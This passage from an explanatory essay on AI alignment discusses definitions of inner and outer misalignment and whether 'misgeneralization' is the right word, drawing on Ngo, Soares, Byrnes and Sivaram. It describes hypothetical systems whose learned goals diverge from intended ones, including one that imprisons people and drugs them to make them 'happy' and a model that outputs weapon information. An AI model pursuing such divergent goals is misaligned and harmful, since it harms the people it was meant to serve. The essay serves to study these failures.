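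A language model is harder to classify, because the predictive stage has no incorrect rewards in this sense. Each recorded continuation is what someone wrote. A developer can change which texts the model is trained on, but that blurs the distinction. The three small programs with a date clue and a style clue made different predictions for the 2035 article because of their inductive biases. If the developer added ten articles that had the date but not the style, one of which turned to a disaster, all three programs would predict 0.1 with enough training, however many other texts there were. We could therefore attribute their original disagreement to their biases or to the ten missing articles, and both explanations would be correct.

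Shah has similarly objected that a failure often has no single root cause. Ngo calls the definition only a rough classification and accepts that it will shift over time. If developers learn to reward models for what happens inside them as well as for their behaviour, more failures will count as outer, because better rewards could have prevented them. Ngo sees this as an advantage, since it turns obscure failures into ones that people know how to fix.

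This definition classifies misbehaviour, so we can apply it only after someone has recognized a behaviour as misbehaviour. Almost everyone would say that the weapon model misbehaves, and the cause is then a fact about how training produced that behaviour. We can trace the other model's prediction of 0.6 to the training texts and the model's biases, but this doesn't tell us whether anything has gone wrong.

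Ngo generally prefers another definition, based on what a model is trying to achieve. A goal is an internal representation of some feature of outcomes that closely tracks how highly the model values those outcomes. A model is misaligned if the goals it pursues for their own sake correlate poorly with human preferences, so nobody has to extend the loss. But a model with no goals is neither aligned nor misaligned, and Ngo notes that we don't know whether GPT-3 internally values some outcomes of a conversation more than others. If the weapon model merely predicts text and has no goals, it is neither aligned nor misaligned under this definition, even though it is dangerous.

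### Whether "misgeneralization" is the right word

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares objects to the term "misgeneralization" in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023). He imagines two AI systems that tell people jokes and buy them flowers during training. The first cares about making people happy, but its concept of happiness differs from ours in extreme cases. Once it is powerful enough, it locks everyone in separate cells and fills them with opiates. The second never cared about happiness. Its kindness came from a balance of other goals, such as wanting energy and memory, and that balance breaks down when it gains new abilities.

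Soares finds "misgeneralization" misleading for both systems, but especially for the second, which had no concept of happiness to extend wrongly. Similarly, people who use condoms aren't misapplying a concept of reproductive fitness inherited from their ancestors, because evolution selected those ancestors for fitness without making it their goal. The distinction matters because developers have to give the first system the right concept, whereas they have to get the second to care about a single concept at all.

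Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that "generalization" can mean however a system acts in situations other than those it was trained in, without describing anything the system does in its mind. In his view, the "mis" reflects the programmer's standpoint, as when a program does Y instead of X and its programmer says, "My software did the wrong thing." Another commenter objected that "misgeneralization" still suggests one natural, correct way to generalize, and proposed "malgeneralization" for an outcome that someone simply dislikes.

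On Byrnes's account, the weapon model misgeneralizes if its programmer wanted weather reports. The model that predicts 0.6 misgeneralizes if its programmer had news in mind, but not if the programmer had fiction in mind. This use of the word is clear, but it makes misgeneralization a relation between a model and a person's plan. As with Hájek's probabilities, the claim that a model misgeneralizes is therefore incomplete until we say whose plan it is relative to.

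In the same discussion, a member of the CoinRun team defended the narrower definition, by which a model misgeneralizes only if it does badly on its training objective. The system with the opiates may not meet that definition, because it could still earn a high reward for making people happy. But the researcher admitted that it is "generally sketchy to extend the reward function beyond the training distribution", and knew of no definition without comparable flaws. Another commenter argued that most training objectives make no sense beyond the kind of data they are defined on. Predicting the next word of human-written text, for example, is limited by what people write. We could define perfect generalization as the best performance on all the available data, but that standard would change whenever someone produced more data.

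### The class a model has learned

Sivaram connects the alignment debate to the reference class problem, as discussed from Venn to Hájek. Sivaram proposes that training gives a model with its own internal objective an implicit reference class, a way of grouping situations it treats as relevantly similar. In this account, inner alignment fails when the model meets situations outside that class and its objective diverges from the intended one. Sivaram expects the divergence to be structured and predictable, because it depends on which features the model learned to rely on.

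The fine-tuning experiments offer some support for the idea that models group situations in ways we can discover. For instance, the model trained on poisonous fish recipes behaved as if it had learned a class of texts about the sea. But the experiments didn't test Sivaram's proposal or show that the models had internal objectives.

We could examine both test cases by changing the article's date. If the weapon model writes sensible forecasts whenever we change the date to 2018, it has learned to treat earlier and later articles differently, and no plausible developer intended that division. For the disaster article, we could change the date and the newspaper format one at a time. If the prediction falls from 0.6 to 0.1 only when the date changes, the model is grouping the article with future-dated texts. This result would be the same whether the model's developers wanted news, wanted fiction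 or never thought about the question.
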